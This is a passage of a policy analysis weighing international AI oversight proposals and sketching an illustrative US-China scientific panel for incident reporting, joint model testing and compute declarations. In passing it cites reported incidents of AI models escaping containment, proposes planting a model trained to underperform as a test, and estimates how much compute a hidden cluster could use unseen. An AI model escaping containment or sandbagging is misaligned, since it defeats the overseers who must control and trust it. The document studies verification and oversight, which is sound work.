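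The limit of 16 chips fits the thresholds of 10²² operations for approval and 10²⁴ for prohibition. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at 40% utilisation 16 of them would take about 18 days to reach the first threshold and about five years to reach the second. A small hidden cluster could therefore carry out a run that needed approval, but could hardly complete a prohibited one. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on better algorithms, which is harder to check, and would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers.

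Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty, under which developers could exceed a compute threshold only with rigorous oversight. A network of national AI safety institutes would audit the developers' models, security and management, and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. The earlier proposals they review set the threshold for regulation anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations.

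The plan by Scholefield and colleagues uses institutions that partly exist, but those institutions would have to make a hard judgement with immature tools. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's warning that tests cannot yet serve as a "certification" of safety. The present network of institutes also does not include China.

Other proposals would build on national regulators or existing alliances. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes a body of national safety authorities that would start by registering models and might later make market access depend on meeting global standards. Canada wants a "technology stability board" modeled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said after talks with other G7 ministers that the board would evaluate models before release,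 according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. On 3 December he called the matter more urgent but did not confirm that anyone would create the board (Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026)). The G7 could move faster than the United Nations, but China is not a member.

Proposals for technical work between the United States and China are more modest. Kimmel recommends a working group that starts by sharing information on incidents and the lessons from them, then moves to closer cooperation. Amodo is building a pilot system, on one rack of chips, that checks what the chips did by repeating parts of the computation. The firm has a commercial interest in such systems, so a panel should wait for independent results.

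| Proposal | Question | Who controls it | Data | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 letter | Did containment fail, and why? | Still open; governments and experts would develop it | Incident reports, public in time | Mandatory reporting, with no legal basis yet |
| MIRI draft | Is anyone training or researching beyond the limits? | A council that begins with the United States and China | Chip locations and use, interviews, intelligence | Prohibitions, sanctions and, if needed, disruption of a project |
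| Conditional treaty | Is the risk of a large model acceptable? | A network of national institutes | Audits of models, security and management | A pause in development |
| Technology stability board | Does a model do what it is supposed to do? | Canada and its allies, if they agree | Tests before release | Undecided; the financial board only recommends |
| US-China technical work | What happened, and how do we test for it? | The two governments | Incident warnings and testing methods | None announced |

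The registry in the scientists' letter and the US-China exchange of methods come closest to an interim panel, because neither requires anyone to accept a limit on AI. Containment standards are further from one because they would already be a form of regulation. The MIRI draft and the conditional treaty need inspectors who can count chips or compare test results across countries, and a panel could test whether such inspectors can work together. Scher and colleagues openly acknowledge that inspections might leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its technological lead.

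### One possible year

The following design is illustrative, and no government has proposed it. Suppose the United States and China sign a twelve-month memorandum in January. The panel consists of three American scientists, three Chinese scientists and three from other countries, say Norway, Singapore and Brazil. One of those other countries provides a small secretariat.

| Months | Work | Report at the end |
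|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | A common format for incidents | The format, and the cases on which members disagreed |
| 5–8 | A joint test of models that anyone can download | Both laboratories' scores, and the reasons for any difference |
| 9–12 | A trial declaration of compute at one site in each country | What the panel confirmed, and what it could not see |

**The incident format.** Each entry would record which model was involved, what it had permission to do, what it did and for how long, how the developer noticed, and which records survive. To test the format, the American and Chinese members would separately sort the same 40 cases into containment failures and other incidents. The cases could include the attack on Hugging Face and some invented ones.

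Suppose the two groups agree on 32 of the 40 cases. If each had labelled half the cases as failures at random, they would have agreed on about 20. They have therefore achieved (32 − 20) / (40 − 20), or 60%, of the possible agreement beyond chance. The format would be good enough to keep using, but not good enough for comparing national totals. The panel would publish the eight disputed cases and rewrite the definitions that caused the disagreements.

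This step could fail even if both governments accept the format. They might report only trivial incidents, or American companies might decline to fill in the reports because no federal law requires them to.

In a joint test, one laboratory in the United States and one in China would run the same 400 tasks on two open models, one American and one Chinese, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and DeepSeek-R1. These models are old, so neither side could learn a secret from them. The tasks would be to find security holes that programmers have already repaired in open-source software.

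If a model solves about half the tasks, the two laboratories' scores should differ by chance by no more than about 7 percentage points in 95% of comparisons. A gap of 15 points would mean they had run the test differently, perhaps with different instructions or a different limit on attempts. Finding the cause would be the most useful result of the exercise. The third-country members could also secretly train a model to do badly on some tasks, give both laboratories a copy, and see whether either noticed.

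Lawyers could stop this step even if the scientists were willing, because software that finds security holes can also help an attacker. The tasks would have to come from public sources, so the answers might be in the models' training data. Equal scores would show that the laboratories followed the same procedure, but would provide little information about a new model.

For the compute declaration, each government would choose one civilian site and report the number and type of chips there and the work they did over 30 days. Panel members would visit the site, count the chips, and compare the declaration with the electricity records and job logs.

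A site with 2,000 chips has 1.44 million chip-hours in 30 days. Suppose the logs account for 95% of them. At 10¹⁵ operations a second and 40% utilisation, the chips could have performed about 10²³ operations in the missing 72,000 chip-hours. That is ten times the MIRI draft's threshold for monitoring and a tenth of its threshold for prohibition. Negotiators would learn from the trial how complete the logs must be to enforce a given limit, before anybody had accepted one.

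American export controls are the most likely reason for failure here. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those it rents abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Washington would learn from a Chinese declaration what chips a site had, and perhaps that some had arrived illegally. Beijing would presumably choose a site with Chinese or legally purchased chips, or ask the United States to promise not to use the declaration to enforce its controls, a promise Congress might dislike.

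If each of the three steps had a 70% chance of going ahead, there would be only about a one-in-three chance that all three would. Every step therefore has to be useful on its own. The governments might also be happy to discuss the incident format for years without going further, as critics suspected governments were doing with the seismologists' studies. To guard against this, the memorandum would expire after twelve months, and the panel would state in every report whether the next step had begun. But a government could then end the panel just by forgetting to renew the memorandum.

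### Can a panel keep up with AI?

The seismologists proposed a worldwide test in 1978 but did not hold it until 1984. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, as METR estimates, it will grow three- to eightfold in a year, so tests designed in January may be too easy by December. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* warns that making computer systems strong enough to contain AI reliably will probably take years, while AI capabilities advance much faster. Scher and colleagues write that delay could also make an agreement harder to verify, as chips spread and AI begins to speed up its own development.

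An interim panel can keep up with frontier AI partly by standardising things that change slowly. An incident format, a way of counting chips and a rule for missing data should all outlast several generations of models. The panel would have to replace its test questions often, but could keep the procedure for comparing two laboratories. As a standing group of scientists, it could also revise technical figures every few months, which a treaty conference or a meeting of foreign ministers could hardly do. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review, Miotti and Wasil want states to reconsider a compute threshold at least once a year, whereas Heim and Koessler think it may need revising "every couple of months".

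A panel that needs a year for three trials would not help if a catastrophic system were only months away. Governments would then have to act on whatever their own agencies and companies told them.

### Data in private hands

The Soviet government could open its test sites because it owned them, but the American government does not own OpenAI's models and often knows little about them. After the Hugging Face attack, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Leaders Letter on OpenAI Hugging Face Incident* (2026) told the Trump administration that Washington had only "a limited view" of what frontier models can do. A government cannot give a panel data it has never received, a problem that also arose with the chemical weapons inspections of the 1990s.

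The panel would need little from companies in the first eight months of the illustrative year, because it would use public models and mostly public incidents. For the compute trial, each government could choose a university or publicly owned centre, although such a site would show little about how a frontier developer works. After that, companies would have to take part. They could sign the same schedule of deliveries as the governments, and the panel would list their missing data as it does for governments.

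Private organizations can also help, as the Natural Resources Defense Council's seismic stations in Kazakhstan showed. A company willing to let the panel repeat a test could move faster than the US government, although competitors that stayed out would keep their own secrets and might benefit from what the company disclosed. China has more authority over its companies than the United States does, but foreign panel members would not know whether it was using that authority to make companies hand over records or to sanitize them. Regular access to unreleased American models will probably require a law.

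### False assurance

A panel that finds nothing may reassure people who should still worry. How much they should relax depends on how likely the panel was to find a problem. Suppose the American government thinks there is a 20% chance that China is running a secret project that breaks a promise. The panel visits one site that China has chosen, and would have had a 5% chance of discovering such a project. If it finds nothing and never raises false alarms, the probability falls to

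0.20 × 0.95 / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 19%.

Washington has learned almost nothing from the visit about whether a secret project exists. If the panel had been 80% likely to discover such a project, finding none would have lowered the probability that one exists to about 5%. Politicians get false assurance when they treat a visit that was unlikely to find a project as if it had been likely to find one.

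The panel should therefore publish each negative finding with an estimate of what its members could have missed. For the illustrative compute trial, the panel would have to state in its report that members saw one site and learned nothing about any other. A government could still quote the report selectively, as China did with the test ban organisation's statement, but the other government and any journalist could then cite the omitted caveat. If either government refuses to accept such a caveat, the panel should not carry out the visit.

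Powers would not remove the problem either, as the inspectors in Syria found.

### A treaty now, or no oversight

Some people think a panel is far too little. VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wrote in November 2026 that lawmakers must urgently pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, and that this "can't wait until 2027". Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% risk of human extinction unacceptable. If they are right about the danger, a year of trials with old models is a poor use of time, and a government that wanted to avoid a ban could use the panel as an excuse.

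They also acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and outline a staged path towards it. A panel could serve as an early stage, provided that the memorandum lets treaty talks begin at any time, without waiting for the panel's results. The negotiators of the complete test ban did not wait for the seismologists to finish either. Supporters of a treaty would have good reason to turn against the panel if ministers began using its unfinished work to justify postponing negotiations.

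Others want no international oversight. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", and in September he was reluctant to add safeguards because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). According to Kimmel, American critics of China argue that it has little incentive to concede anything in direct talks and that long negotiations suit it when it likes the status quo. They also point to its weak enforcement of earlier promises on trade and computer crime. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, considers the EU's AI Act sufficient to address the risks from rogue systems.

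The critics are right that the leading country gives up more by being open. If American models are ahead, an equal exchange of information about the newest models would favour China. This is a good reason to begin with public models and to require each delivery of information to be reciprocal. The argument is weaker against sharing incident reports, because Washington also wants to know about Chinese models. Bessent complains that attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models.

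Virkkunen's point holds for models on the European market, but the EU cannot inspect a data centre in China or the United States. The best assurance for people who object to any international body on principle is probably that the panel could not forbid anything and would expire after twelve months. If a joint test of two old public models revealed too much, either government could decline to renew the panel.
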